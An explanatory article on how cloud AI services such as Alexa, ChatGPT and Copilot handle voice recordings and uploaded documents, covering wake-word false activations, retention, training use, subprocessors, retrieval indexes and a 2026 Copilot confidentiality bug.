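# Privacy of voice commands and documents sent to cloud AI services: retention, training use and what they mean for users

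## Who handles your words when you use a cloud AI service

Cloud AI services are programs that answer requests by sending them over the internet to another company's computers. They include voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa, chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and many of the transcription, translation and summary features in ordinary apps. Much of what people say, type or upload to these services is personal. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes chat histories as a rich store of preferences, habits and secrets, because people tell chatbots private things to get advice that fits them. What happens to this material after the answer comes back depends on which companies received it and on the agreements between those companies, only one of which the user has often accepted.

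### Why the work happens on someone else's computers

The most obvious reason your words leave your device is processing power. A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text by predicting one word after another, and the bigger ones need far more computing power than a speaker or phone can supply. The Washington Times (2025) reported, for example, that three of Amazon's Echo models (the fourth-generation Echo Dot, the Echo Show 10 and the Echo Show 15) could process audio themselves until Amazon ended the option on March 28, 2025. According to Tom's Guide's *Amazon is removing this privacy feature from its Echo smart speakers*, Amazon told the affected owners that the generative AI in its new Alexa+ required more processing power. It moved them to the "don't save recordings" setting, which still sends audio to Amazon's servers, where Amazon deletes it after answering.

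That reason is believable, though it may not be the cloud's only attraction. Even under that setting, Amazon keeps a text transcript for a while, partly to improve its services, according to the October 2026 version of its *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*.

The companies that run the models are often short of computers too. Built In's *OpenAI Is Building Its Own Global AI Infrastructure* reports that OpenAI, which ran everything on Microsoft's cloud until 2023, had to stagger a model launch in February 2025 because it had "run out of GPUs", the chips that do the computing. OpenAI has since made deals with Amazon, Oracle, CoreWeave and Google as well.

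Several companies may handle your words when you use a cloud AI service. The first may be an app developer, which builds its own product on a model it does not own. A provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Amazon, runs the model, and a cloud host owns the machines. Subcontractors carry traffic, store data, answer support requests or check suspicious content. One company can fill more than one of these roles, and Amazon fills nearly all of them for Alexa.

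OpenAI publishes the names of the outside companies that handle content from its business plans and from its API, the interface through which app developers reach its models. The list of July 9, 2026 named 19 companies. Six supply cloud infrastructure, Cloudflare delivers traffic, and TaskUs and Accenture handle customer support and help moderate content, partly from the Philippines. Many of the 19 will never handle a given request. Support staff get only what a customer chooses to share in a support case, and moderators get samples of what OpenAI's models have flagged. Consumers get less detail. OpenAI's *US privacy policy*, updated May 18, 2026, lists kinds of vendor, such as hosting, customer service and web analytics, without naming the firms.

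### One letter, three routes

Suppose a woman receives a hospital letter with a test result. She dictates a message to her brother about it, then uploads the letter to an AI service and asks what the findings mean. The letter shows her name, date of birth and patient number, her consultant's name, and a line about her mother's illness. Whose rules apply to the message and the letter depends on which product she used.

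**A smart speaker.** If she dictates to an Echo, she deals with Amazon, which makes the device and runs the service. The device sends a recording to Amazon's cloud, where Amazon transcribes it and works out the reply. Amazon's *Alexa Terms of Use*, last updated May 14, 2026, and its general privacy notice govern all this. A medical result is clearly sensitive personal data, and the terms advise customers not to share such data with Alexa if they do not want Amazon to use it for the purposes in the terms.

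When a request needs a third-party service, such as one of the add-on programs that Amazon calls skills, Amazon may also send the content of the request to that service, including a text transcript. Skill developers do not get the voice recording, but they work under their own terms, and deleting a recording at Amazon does not delete their copy of the request.

Amazon also sells a version of Alexa to businesses, under different rules. Under the *Alexa Smart Properties Terms of Use*, Amazon deletes voice recordings after processing them and retains the other interactions. The records Amazon keeps of the same spoken command can therefore differ depending on who registered the device.

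If she uploads the letter to a **consumer chatbot**, such as ChatGPT through a personal account, her agreement is with the provider. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since January 1, cover its services for individuals, and its privacy policy covers how it handles personal data. Residents of the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK get separate versions of both. OpenAI may use her content to improve its services, including to train models, unless she opts out.

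A paid personal subscription is still a consumer plan. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, found that ChatGPT Plus subscribers had the same training default as free users. With a business account, the employer is the customer, and OpenAI does not train on the organization's data by default. But under OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated November 13, 2026, the employer's administrators may be able to access, share and remove what people put into a ChatGPT Enterprise workspace.

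A personal account can also become part of a business account without the user intending it. If the woman registered hers with a work email address, OpenAI may move it into her employer's business account. She must receive notice first, but after the transfer the administrator can access the account's content, presumably including a hospital letter she uploaded.

**An app built on a provider's model.** Suppose she uses a small app that explains medical letters. The developer has no model of its own, so the app sends her letter to OpenAI or one of its competitors through an LLM API and shows her the reply. She has accepted the terms of the developer, which has in turn accepted those of the provider.

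The contract between those two companies determines much of what happens to her letter. In the May 2025 version of its services agreement (a later version took effect in January 2026), OpenAI promises not to use customers' content to develop or improve its services unless the customer explicitly agrees. The customer here is the developer, which is responsible for what its users do and must obtain any consents from them that OpenAI needs to deliver the service.

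Under the data processing addendum in force since January 1, 2026, OpenAI acts as a "data processor", a company that handles personal data on another's instructions. The developer warrants that it has given people the necessary notices, and is responsible for configuration choices such as retention periods and deletion. If the woman asks OpenAI to delete her letter, OpenAI will not act on the request without the developer's authorization, and may redirect her to the developer.

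Someone who uses an app built on OpenAI's API could easily read the wrong privacy policy. OpenAI's own policy is public and easy to find, but it doesn't cover content that OpenAI processes for API customers. OpenAI's promise not to train on API content binds only OpenAI. The app's developer also has access to what the user sends, and what it may do with a copy depends on its own privacy policy and the law.

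### Why the provider can stay out of sight

A user of such an app may not know that it sends data to a provider, let alone which one. Apple's App Store guidelines, as quoted by Cult of Mac, now require developers to disclose where they share personal data with third parties, "including with third-party AI", and to get explicit permission first. Apple enforces the rule at least some of the time. In *iOS App Review*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer complains that Apple repeatedly rejected an app for not explaining what data it sent to an AI service, naming the recipient or asking permission. The rule helps people who install apps from Apple's store, but websites do not go through the same review.

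The chain can also be longer than one developer and one provider. Google's *Big Sur AI Subprocessors*, dated November 6, 2025, lists five companies or services behind one AI product: OpenAI and Microsoft Azure run the language models, Google's and Amazon's clouds host the product, and Datadog measures performance. The companies in a chain can also change. Berry (2026) notes in *OpenAI Subprocessor Role Changes Copilot's Risk Profile* that Microsoft added OpenAI as a subcontractor for some of its Copilot office assistants as of June 2026. Until then, Microsoft had by default run OpenAI's models for Copilot on its own infrastructure. Now OpenAI's infrastructure can handle some of the requests, though office workers would have little reason to notice because they still type into the same Copilot window.

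People can also send documents to a cloud AI service without seeking out an AI product. *Privacy Considerations with AI Tools*, a guide last reviewed in August 2026 by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, gives the example of Adobe Acrobat. Acrobat was once a plain PDF reader but now has AI features through which people may inadvertently send the contents of private documents to cloud services. The woman with the hospital letter might do this by opening it in Acrobat and pressing a button marked "summarize". EFF also warns that add-ons will likely have different privacy practices from the program they attach to.

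### What encryption does and doesn't do

Content normally travels encrypted, but this doesn't usually hide it from the service that receives it. According to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, the company encrypts the business data it stores and protects data in transit with TLS, the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser. TLS scrambles data between two endpoints, so somebody watching the Wi-Fi network or the cable sees nothing useful. In ordinary use, the server at the receiving end has to unscramble the data because the model computes its reply from the words themselves.

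Another company may hold your text in readable form before the AI provider does. For example, OpenAI uses Cloudflare's service to decrypt, within the chosen region, API requests sent to its US and European regional addresses. Encrypting stored data mainly protects it from outsiders who get hold of the disks, since the provider can still decrypt it when its systems need it. Some business customers can control their own keys, which somewhat limits the provider's access.

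With end-to-end encryption, which some messaging apps use, only the sender's and recipient's devices can unscramble a message. If the woman sends her brother the news through such an app, the company behind the app cannot read it. But if she dictated the message through a cloud service, that service received her words before the messaging app encrypted them.

### What can happen after the reply

Once the reply has gone out, the provider (or the app developer, with its own copy) can do five further things with the letter and the dictated message:

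- store them, which is what "retention" means;
- have employees or contractors read or listen to them, usually called human review;
- use them to build or improve models, or "training use";
- share them with others, such as connected apps or government authorities;
- let the assistant draw on them in later conversations, as a kind of memory.

These are separate decisions, so users can infer little about the others from a promise about one. Data covered by the promise people see most often, "not used for training", may still be stored. According to OpenAI's API documentation as of November 2026, the company has not trained on API content since March 1, 2023, unless the customer opts in. The documentation's table of API functions has "No" in the training column on every row, but most of the same rows show 30 days of abuse monitoring logs, which are copies of prompts and replies that OpenAI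 keeps to detect misuse. Uploaded files stay until somebody deletes them or they reach a preset expiry date. The hospital letter could therefore stay on OpenAI's servers for years without ever being used to train a model, and the app developer would be the one able to delete it. Approved customers can get an arrangement called zero data retention, which has its own exceptions.

Deleting data does not undo training on it. Amazon says it may keep using systems trained on a customer's data after deleting the data. Information that an assistant saves from a conversation can also remain after the conversation is deleted. When a customer deletes Alexa recordings and transcripts, Amazon may still keep attachments, notes and preferences to personalize Alexa's answers. If the woman deleted her chat about the test result, she would want to check separately what the assistant had saved from it.

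When a ChatGPT user connects an outside app, OpenAI may send the app relevant parts of the user's content. The app's own terms then apply, and OpenAI disclaims responsibility for what happens to that content.

Mireshghallah and Li reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025 and found that 92% dealt either with models memorizing their training data or with cryptographic protection against the leaking of chats. They argue that other harms are more pressing, such as misleading consent screens and AI agents that pass data along, though their count can't show how often each harm occurs. Their classification also distinguishes harms in which the model is not directly involved, such as when a breach or a lawsuit exposes a stored chat. A person can therefore lose control of a conversation even if no model ever learned from it.

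### People who agreed to nothing

The hospital letter is also about the consultant and the woman's mother, and the dictated message concerns her brother. None of them accepted the providers' terms. The providers deal with this by having the user vouch for other people. Whoever sets up Alexa agrees to Amazon's terms on behalf of everyone who uses it under that account. That includes children and visitors, but not a relative whom someone only mentions. A ChatGPT user warrants to OpenAI that she has all the "rights, licenses, and permissions" needed for what she uploads, and an app developer gives a similar warranty for everything its users send. Few people are likely to get their mother's permission before asking what a letter means.

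Some features collect information about non-users more directly. If a ChatGPT user chooses to connect their phone contacts, OpenAI uploads information from the address book, including about people who have never used its services, and tells the user if any of them later sign up.

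## How a voice command gets from the microphone to the model

An Amazon Echo listens continuously for its wake word, the phrase (usually "Alexa") after which it starts sending audio to Amazon. McClure (2026) points out in *The Reason Your Amazon Alexa Devices Are Always Listening* that listening all the time is different from recording all the time. The difference depends on a small program inside the speaker, which has to pick the wake word out of everything a household says and makes mistakes.

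### Waiting for one word

Apple described its version of this program in an article on Siri from the time of iOS 17 (2023). On an iPhone, a low-power chip takes in sound continuously and keeps the latest stretch in a ring buffer, a small piece of memory where new sound overwrites old. For each short slice of sound, a first detector estimates the probability of each speech sound in the trigger phrase, and of silence and background noise. It then combines the estimates from successive slices into one score for the whole phrase. If the score is too low, the phone throws the audio away.

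Apple sets this first detector to let doubtful cases through. A larger model on the phone's main processor then checks them more strictly. The phone also compares the voice with a stored profile of its owner, so a stranger saying "Hey Siri" shouldn't wake it.

For Amazon's speakers, the best description comes from outsiders. Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, took full control of a first-generation Echo and extracted its encryption keys, which let them read its traffic with Amazon. Its detector gave each candidate sound a score between 0 and 1:

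- Above 0.57, the Echo woke up and started sending audio.
- Between 0.1 and 0.57, it registered a "near miss". The light stayed off and no audio left the device.
- While the Echo was playing music or in a call, the threshold for waking dropped to 0.43, presumably because noise also lowers the scores of real wake words.

These wake-word detectors are tiny. The one for "Computer" took up less than 2 MB, yet the Echo spent about half its processor time on wake-word detection. *Multichannel Keyword Spotting for Noisy Conditions*, by Saladukha, Koriabkin and colleagues (2025) at the Russian technology company Yandex, describes a more recent detector with about 750,000 parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Large language models have billions. The detectors' small size probably helps explain why a speaker sometimes confuses "Alexa" with "a lesson".

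### A second check, after the upload

Once the score passes the threshold, the light comes on and the Echo starts streaming. The stream includes audio from just before the wake word, which the device still has in memory. Schönherr and colleagues measured about half a second of this earlier audio, and the October 2026 version of Amazon's privacy page still mentions "a fraction of a second".

Amazon's servers then look for the wake word again, using a much more powerful model than the speaker could run. Amazon added this check in 2017. If the servers don't find the word, they signal the Echo to stop, and the light goes out. The whole process takes one or two seconds.

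By then, the Echo has already sent at least one or two seconds of sound from the room. The cloud check can cut an accidental recording short but can't prevent one, because it analyzes the recording itself. If the servers also mistake the sound for the wake word, the upload can easily run to ten seconds or more. That is long enough to capture a sentence or two of private conversation, and people have sued over such recordings.

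How often the cloud check also accepted false triggers varied by company. Schönherr and colleagues found that for several wake words, it accepted about half of them. Microsoft's check for its assistant Cortana accepted only 8 out of 197. The researchers inferred this mostly from how long each speaker's light stayed on, so the numbers are approximate, but the gap is large enough to suggest that some companies could have filtered much better than they did.

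A second check can also run on the device. In 2017, according to Apple, its servers checked again that a request began with "Hey Siri". By iOS 17, newer Apple devices could do the later checks themselves. One filter checks how many possible wordings the speech recognizer has found. A real request such as "Siri, what time is it?" usually has one clear reading, while background chatter has several competing ones. Another filter looks for uses of "Siri" in which nobody is addressing the assistant, as in a conversation about the product. Running these checks on the device takes a fairly capable processor, which a cheap speaker may not have.

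Amazon also tries to stop its own commercials from waking people's speakers. The Echo that Schönherr and colleagues examined held 50 acoustic fingerprints, short codes that identify particular recordings, and Amazon replaced most of them about once a week. The Echo reported matches to Amazon, and the researchers worried that Amazon could use these reports to work out what a household watches, though they had no evidence that it did.

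The Echo sent microphone audio only while its light was on. Network traffic suggested that the same was true of all but one of the other brands tested. The exception, a speaker from the Chinese company Xiaomi, seemed to upload sounds that resembled its wake word for a second check without lighting up.

### Why the mistakes don't go away

Wake-word detectors make two kinds of error. In a 2018 article on "Hey Siri", Apple calls them false rejects, when the user says the phrase and nothing happens, and false accepts, when the device wakes to something else, such as "are you serious". Engineers usually count false rejects as a share of all real wake words and false accepts per hour of audio. Lowering a detector's threshold reduces false rejects but increases false accepts.

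Somebody has to choose how many accidental recordings are acceptable. When Saladukha and colleagues set their detectors to allow one false alarm every ten hours, the detectors missed between 5.5% and 8.8% of the 40,000 real wake words in the test. *Toward Elastic Speech Inference* (2026) used a looser limit of up to one false alarm every two hours. These settings are for laboratory comparisons, and a company might well choose a different one for a product. A company probably feels more pressure to avoid missed wake words than false alarms, because users notice at once and are annoyed when a speaker ignores them, while a false alarm in an empty kitchen with the radio on may bother nobody.

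Checking again after transcription runs into the same problem. *Not All Speech Is Intent* (Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav, 2026), a paper by Samsung researchers, covers false alarms that are particularly hard to catch, in which the television plays something like the wake word followed by a plausible command. The researchers tested a language model that judged, from the transcript and features of the sound, whether the user had meant to wake the assistant. When the model suppressed a request only if it was at least 90% confident that the waking was accidental, it caught 25% of the accidents and wrongly suppressed 11% of the genuine requests that had background noise or similar problems. At an 85% threshold, it caught 55% of the accidents and wrongly suppressed 21% of those genuine requests. Adding a component that learned from users' reactions, such as saying "stop", raised the share of accidents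 caught at the 90% threshold to 41%, still less than half, and lowered the share of those genuine requests suppressed to 6.5%.

About 36% of the 3,667 interactions in Samsung's dataset were unintended, but the dataset's make-up doesn't show how common accidental activations are in ordinary use.

### Two experiments from 2020

The main evidence on how often smart speakers activate by accident is still two experiments from around 2020 that played hours of recorded speech to rows of speakers. Comparable independent tests of the speakers on sale in 2026 are hard to find, so these results are best treated as evidence about older devices.

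Schönherr and colleagues put 11 speakers from eight manufacturers in a soundproof chamber, with a light sensor taped over each speaker's indicator. They played 13 samples, each 24 hours long, from television shows, newscasts and collections of recorded speech. They played every sample twice, replayed each suspected trigger ten times, and excluded cases where someone had said the wake word or a closely related word, such as "Alexander". Among the Echo's four wake words, "Alexa" had the most false activations (99) and "Echo" the fewest (43). Google's speaker had 16. The triggers included "commuter" for "Computer", "a city" for "Hey Siri" and, in an episode of *The Simpsons*, a car horn for "Alexa". About six hours of non-speech noise caused no activations.

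In *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) played 134 hours of 12 Netflix shows, containing more than a million words, to seven smart speakers. They played everything twice in Boston and twice in London. They filmed the speakers' lights, monitored the network traffic and checked the recordings that Amazon and Google showed in the user's account. They found no sign that the speakers recorded constantly, but almost every time a speaker lit up by mistake, it sent audio to the cloud. For the Amazon and Google speakers, the lights and the account histories agreed in over 96% of cases.

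For three of the products that both groups tested, the numbers are surprisingly far apart:

| Speaker and wake word | Schönherr and colleagues, 312 hours of audio | Dubois and colleagues, 134 hours of audio |
|---|---|---|
| Harman Kardon Invoke, "Cortana" | 197 (0.63 per hour) | 54 (0.40 per hour) |
| Amazon Echo Dot, "Echo" | 43 (0.14 per hour) | 53 (0.40 per hour) |
| Apple HomePod, "Hey Siri" | 8 (0.03 per hour) | 51 (0.38 per hour) |

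The HomePod looks like one of the best speakers in the first experiment and one of the worst in the second. The experiments used different generations of Echo Dot, different software and different audio. Their methods may also explain part of the gap. Schönherr and colleagues kept a trigger only if they could reproduce it, while Dubois and colleagues found that most accidental activations happened in fewer than a quarter of their playings. The same sentence from the same show would activate a speaker in one playing and not in another. So it would be unwise to choose a speaker based on either table of results, or to expect that avoiding certain words will prevent accidental activations.

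Dubois and colleagues also report that unclear or foreign speech caused more activations. *Narcos*, which has a lot of Spanish dialogue, caused the most activations per word. People who speak English with a strong accent, or from across the room, may therefore get more accidental recordings, although a test with television actors can't confirm this.

### What this could mean for one household

The number of times a smart speaker activates by accident each month is roughly its rate of accidental activations per hour of speech, times the hours of speech near it each day, times 30. For a household with four hours of conversation and television within range each day, the monthly number is about 120 times the hourly rate.

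The highest rate in the study by Dubois and colleagues, 0.95 activations per hour, was for one smart speaker during one show, *The West Wing*. Across all the shows, the speaker that activated most often had 54 distinct activations in 134 hours, or 0.40 per hour. That count includes every moment that activated the speaker in either of two playings, but a household usually hears a conversation once. A single playing would have caused 27 to 54 activations on average, or 0.2 to 0.4 per hour.

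This gives 24 to 48 accidental activations a month for the worst speakers. The setting Yandex's engineers used, one false alarm in ten hours, would give 12, and the rate Schönherr and colleagues found for the HomePod would give about three. If activations lasted five seconds on average, even the highest estimate would mean only four minutes of unintended audio a month. Most people would probably tolerate that, but they can't choose which four minutes are captured. Dubois and colleagues found that the longest 10% of the HomePod's activations lasted at least ten seconds.

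These sums also leave out recordings that begin without a wake word. Alexa's Follow Up Mode lets the user make another request without repeating "Alexa" and, on some devices, interrupt the assistant while it talks. Amazon turns this mode on for compatible devices when a customer joins Alexa+. A light shows when the Echo is ready for a follow-up and when it is recording, but a remark to someone else in the room could presumably be streamed too.

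### From sound to answer

If both checks were right and the woman did say "Alexa", software has to turn the recording on Amazon's servers into an answer. The two main ways of doing this differ in whether the language model receives her voice or only her words.

The older method uses a chain of separate programs. A speech recognizer turns the recording into text, a language model or simpler program works out a reply, and a speech synthesizer reads the reply aloud. The Echo that Schönherr and colleagues examined received the spoken answer as an MP3 file, and Amazon's server signaled the device to stop sending microphone audio only at that point.

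The newer approach gives the sound directly to a language model trained to process audio. *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026), a survey of such systems, describes the trade-offs of each approach. A chain is slower, passes mistakes from one program to the next, and drops the tone of voice, so a sarcastic "great news" reads like a sincere one. A model that takes audio can keep these cues, but it is harder to see how it reached a decision. Some of these models can listen and talk at the same time. One, Moshi, handles the user's speech and its own as parallel streams and can in theory respond within 160 milliseconds.

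Speed also creates a privacy risk. Xu and colleagues note that a system may start to act on a request before the speaker has finished it. If the woman says "tell my brother the results are back, no, wait, just ask him to call me", the system could already be sending him the first half of the sentence when she corrects herself.

The user's voice has to be sent to the model only if the model takes audio directly. If a separate program transcribes the command first, that program can run on the phone, which then sends just the text. An app developer could also hire one company to transcribe and another to run the language model, so that the second never receives the recording. But if a single company does both steps on its own servers, it still receives the recording, and the difference is mostly in which of its programs process the sound.

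Amazon transcribes each spoken request to help Alexa interpret it. This is consistent with a chain, in which one system turns speech into text and the model receives the text, though a company could also give the model the audio. Dictation on the Alexa website is a clearer example, because the user sees the text in the chat window and can correct it before submitting it. Amazon transcribes the speech in its cloud, so it receives the audio even if the user never submits the text. It deletes that audio after transcribing it.

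### The end of "Do Not Send Voice Recordings"

Until March 28, 2025, Amazon offered local processing on three Echo models through a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings". Only users in the United States whose device was set to English could turn it on, as Jackson (2025) reports in *Do You Hear What I Hear?*.

Echo users who turned on the "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" setting still sent Amazon some audio. According to Amazon's help text, quoted in the blog post *Alexa Removing “Do Not Send Voice Recordings” Feature*, the Echo still uploaded sound for calls, messages, announcements and the Alexa Guard security feature. A woman dictating a message to her brother might therefore have sent Amazon her voice with the setting on.

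When Amazon moved these users to "Don't save recordings", it also deleted their saved recordings and disabled their voice ID, the feature that tells members of a household apart. The wake word still determines when the Echo starts to send audio, and the change affected what happens to a command after that point. Shibu (2025) therefore overstates the change in *Amazon Is Ending an Important Privacy Feature for Alexa Echo Devices* by writing that users had to choose between giving Amazon "access to everything they say" and giving up their Echo.

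Besides the need for more processing power, Amazon cited the setting's low use, which it put at less than 0.03% of customers, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. That figure is a poor measure of demand, since most customers couldn't have used the setting even if they had wanted to.

Umar Iqbal, a computer scientist at Washington University in St. Louis, agreed in an interview with WashU that such devices can't run large AI models, but criticized the lack of transparency and control. Iqbal pointed to Apple as a company that is more selective about what it sends to the cloud. *Everything you say to an Alexa speaker will now be sent* (2025), by Kathy Reid of the Australian National University, argues that users lost two protections at once: local processing ended, and customers who refuse to let Amazon save their recordings now lose personalization. Reid also saw the change as a way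 to make the speakers profitable.

Probably the best objection came from a Reddit user, quoted by WFTV, who had "zero interest in the enhanced Alexa". Amazon's point about processing power explains why Alexa+ has to run in the cloud, but not why people who were happy with the old Alexa, on devices that could already process their speech, had to start sending recordings. Amazon probably decided that maintaining a separate system for so few customers wasn't worth it, which is an understandable business reason but not a technical one.

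Jackson interprets the change as a way to collect more voice data for AI training. This is doubtful for the recordings of customers who lost the setting, because Amazon moved them to an option that deletes the audio. It could still be true of their transcripts, which Amazon keeps for a while.

As of October 2026, an Echo detects the wake word on the device and sends the command to the cloud. Some models can also recognize sounds such as a smoke alarm or breaking glass if the owner sets this up.

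Siri does more locally, at least on newer hardware. According to Apple's iOS 17 article, it can detect the wake word, recognize the owner's voice and recognize speech on the device. The blogger who quoted Amazon's help text believed in 2025 that Siri on an iPhone sends Apple only transcripts, but assumed that a HomePod isn't powerful enough to transcribe speech itself.

Schönherr and colleagues found in 2020 that Google, like Amazon, checked for the wake word once on the speaker and again in the cloud. Google has since been replacing its Assistant with Gemini, and how the work is divided between the device and the cloud now depends on the product. A Gemini phone or speaker may not follow either Apple's arrangement or Google's old one.

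### What a voice gives away

A recording of "message my brother that the results are back" contains information beyond those words, most obviously about who is talking. Apple's system builds a profile of an iPhone owner's voice from five short sentences, such as "Hey Siri, send a message", and stores it on the phone. The profile can filter out most other people but is no substitute for a password. Schönherr and colleagues note that a similar voice or a recording can get past this kind of feature.

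A voice recording can also reveal where a person comes from and where they are. Amazon says it needs real recordings for training because customers have different dialects and accents and use Alexa in different acoustic surroundings. Saraswat and colleagues' system used the speaker's pitch and speaking rate, and human annotators had labelled the recordings for things like car noise. A company with such labels knows that a request came from somebody driving, whatever the request was about.

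Researchers have also trained models to estimate a speaker's age or mood, and to look for signs of illnesses such as Parkinson's disease and depression. A model that is accurate on clean recordings made in a clinic may not be accurate on a short command shouted across a kitchen, and a provider that could make such guesses may not be making them. Anyone who tried would need the recording, because a transcript would leave out details such as a shake in the woman's voice as she dictated the message about her test result.

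A voice command can also record other people in the room. In Samsung's data, 525 of the 2,358 intentional requests had one other person talking in the background, and another 159 had a small group. An iPhone that wakes only for its owner gives them little protection, because once it is awake the microphone picks up whoever is speaking. Smart speakers wake for anybody, including guests, even if voice profiles are set up. Dubois and colleagues included everyone within range of the microphone among the people an accidental recording could harm.

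## How documents are sent to the model and what they reveal

Users know what they said in a voice command, which rarely lasts more than a few seconds, but they may not have read all of a document they upload, which can run to hundreds of pages. Documents also leave more copies behind on their way to the model than voice commands do.

### From file to prompt

Before a language model can use a file, software has to convert it into text or images and put these in the prompt, the complete input from which the model computes its reply. OpenAI's *File inputs*, a guide for app developers, describes how the conversion depends on the type of file:

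- From a PDF, the software extracts the text and an image of each page, and the model gets both.
- From a Word file or a slide deck, it extracts only the text and leaves out pictures and charts.
- From a spreadsheet, it takes up to the first 1,000 rows of each sheet and adds a summary that a model has written.

Anthropic's *PDF support* describes the same treatment of PDFs, and one request can include up to 600 pages. Page images show the model more than the typed text. If the woman scanned her hospital letter, the model would also get the letterhead, the consultant's signature and anything she had scribbled in the margin.

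The prompt also contains material that the user never sees. According to OpenAI, it can include hidden instructions from OpenAI, the app developer's instructions, descriptions of the tools the model may use, and the conversation so far.

By default, the model treats each request as new, so each prompt has to include the earlier conversation. The app sends the previous messages again with every question, or OpenAI adds them from its own storage. Either way, OpenAI charges again for all the earlier input. According to Anthropic, a page of text typically takes up 1,500 to 3,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. If the woman's letter has two pages and she asks five questions about it, the five prompts together contain 15,000 to 30,000 tokens of its text, not counting the page images.

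So if she notices at the third question that the letter mentions her mother's illness, asking the assistant to ignore that line won't remove it from the prompt. The app will send the line again with the fourth and fifth questions, unless it trims older messages. To keep the line out of later prompts, she would have to start a new conversation with a version of the letter that omits it, but the first three prompts would already have been sent with the line included.

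### Long files and search by meaning

Sending a long file with every question is slow and expensive, and the longest files don't fit in a prompt at all. Developers can instead store a file in a searchable index and send the model only the relevant parts. OpenAI's *Retrieval* explains how this works:

1. The software splits the file into passages of up to 800 tokens. Each passage overlaps the one before it by 400 tokens, so the index holds most of a long file twice.
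2. A model turns each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. When the user asks something, the software turns the question into numbers too and finds the passages that come closest. By default it returns up to ten, which the app can add to the prompt.

This kind of search doesn't depend on matching words. In OpenAI's example, the best match for "When did we go to the moon?" is a sentence about the first lunar landing that shares no keywords with the question. A sentence about eating a moon cake shares more words with the question but scores much lower.

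With the index, each prompt exposes less of the document, but the whole document is stored in a form that is very easy to search. Somebody looking through the woman's medical file for hereditary illness wouldn't need to guess which words her doctors had used. This helps her when she searches the file, but it would also help anyone else who got access.

OpenAI warns that search results may still include passages from a file for a short time after a developer removes it from the index.

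### Counting the copies of one letter

Suppose the woman uses the small app that explains medical letters, and its developer uploads her letter to OpenAI, indexes it and leaves most settings alone. Going by the documentation for OpenAI's API, the letter or something made from it could then exist in six forms at OpenAI:

- **The uploaded file**, complete, including any parts that the model never gets.
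- **The search index**, with the text in overlapping passages and an embedding for each.
- **The prompt**, which contains the text, the page images and her question. Each new question produces another one.
- **The abuse monitoring log**, which may include both prompts and replies.
- **The prompt cache**. While processing a prompt, the model computes large tables of numbers, and OpenAI may keep those for the beginning of the prompt to avoid computing them again. The cache doesn't contain the words themselves, but it comes directly from them, so it would be risky to treat it as anonymous.
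- **The reply**, which probably repeats the main findings. OpenAI saves replies by default, and the developer can view them in a dashboard.

The developer may also have a copy of the letter and the reply on its own servers, and the original is still on the woman's phone. Some of OpenAI's copies last for hours at most, while others stay until somebody deletes them.

A careful developer can avoid about half of these copies by attaching the letter directly to the request instead of uploading it separately, skipping the index, which a two-page letter hardly needs, and turning off the saving of replies. The log and the cache may still hold some data for a while. The woman can't tell from the app's screen whether the developer has taken these steps, and "we deleted your file" could be true of only the first copy on the list.

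### When the assistant chooses the documents

People who upload a file choose which one to send. A connector links an assistant to another account, such as an email inbox or a cloud drive, and lets the assistant fetch content itself. The user gives permission once. After that, when the user asks a question, the model can write a search query, the connector returns whatever matches, and the results go into the prompt.

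If the woman connected her email and asked when her next hospital appointment was, the assistant might retrieve the appointment letter and also her brother's long message about their mother, because it mentions the same hospital. She wouldn't have selected either document herself, and she might never learn that her brother's message was sent to the provider.

Content the assistant fetches can then become part of the stored conversation. OpenAI offers developers a feature that saves conversations, which can include tool output as well as messages. Deleting the brother's email from the inbox would presumably not delete that copy. Mireshghallah and Li point out that OpenAI and Anthropic both offer connectors, and that the data these connectors bring in is often scattered and takes manual work to remove completely.

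Users don't always get to decide whether an AI assistant can access their data. Mireshghallah and Li report that a July 2025 update automatically gave Google's Gemini access to data from Phone, Messages and WhatsApp, even when Gemini's activity setting was off.

At work, an assistant can often search far more than one person's inbox. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) describes a comedy sketch in which an employee asks Microsoft Copilot for help with her goals for the next quarter. Copilot finds a file called "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and advises her to plan for losing her job. Microsoft says that Copilot shows people only what they already have permission to view. But employees often have permission to view much more than anyone intended, through old groups, public links and sites open to the whole company. Microsoft lists this as one of the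 most common risks when a company starts using Copilot.

Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity told John that his firm had seen "many cases" of AI agents revealing information to employees who shouldn't have had access to it. Bargury gave no figures, and Zenity sells products for monitoring such agents, so it benefits if companies worry about them. But his explanation makes sense. Permission systems relied partly on the tedium of snooping through thousands of folders, which doesn't deter software.

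### The Copilot fault of early 2026

Companies that use Microsoft 365 can label an email or document "Confidential" and set up a rule that keeps Copilot from processing anything with that label. In early 2026 this rule failed for the Sent Items and Drafts folders, so Copilot Chat could process labelled emails in them. According to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), customers first reported the problem on January 21. Microsoft issued an advisory on February 3 that blamed a "code issue", and by February 10 it was distributing a fix.

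Microsoft told ITPro, as quoted in *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". This is probably right, because the user had written the emails and they were in the user's own folders. But a company that sets up such a rule may be more worried about an AI system processing emails than about employees reading their own, and the rule didn't prevent that processing for several weeks. Microsoft also said that its data protection policies had "remained intact", even though the rule wasn't being applied.

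The emails may also have included other people's words. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026) presumes that Copilot could read whole threads in these folders, including the messages that users had replied to.

Office365ITPros was surprised that Microsoft's testing had missed the fault, since Sent Items is an obvious place to look for confidential emails. After the fix, it tested the rule again with a labelled email about a fictitious "Project Bunny". The working rule still let Copilot find the message and mention that it existed. Copilot answered that it had found an internal reference to the project but couldn't disclose the content.

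### What else is in the file

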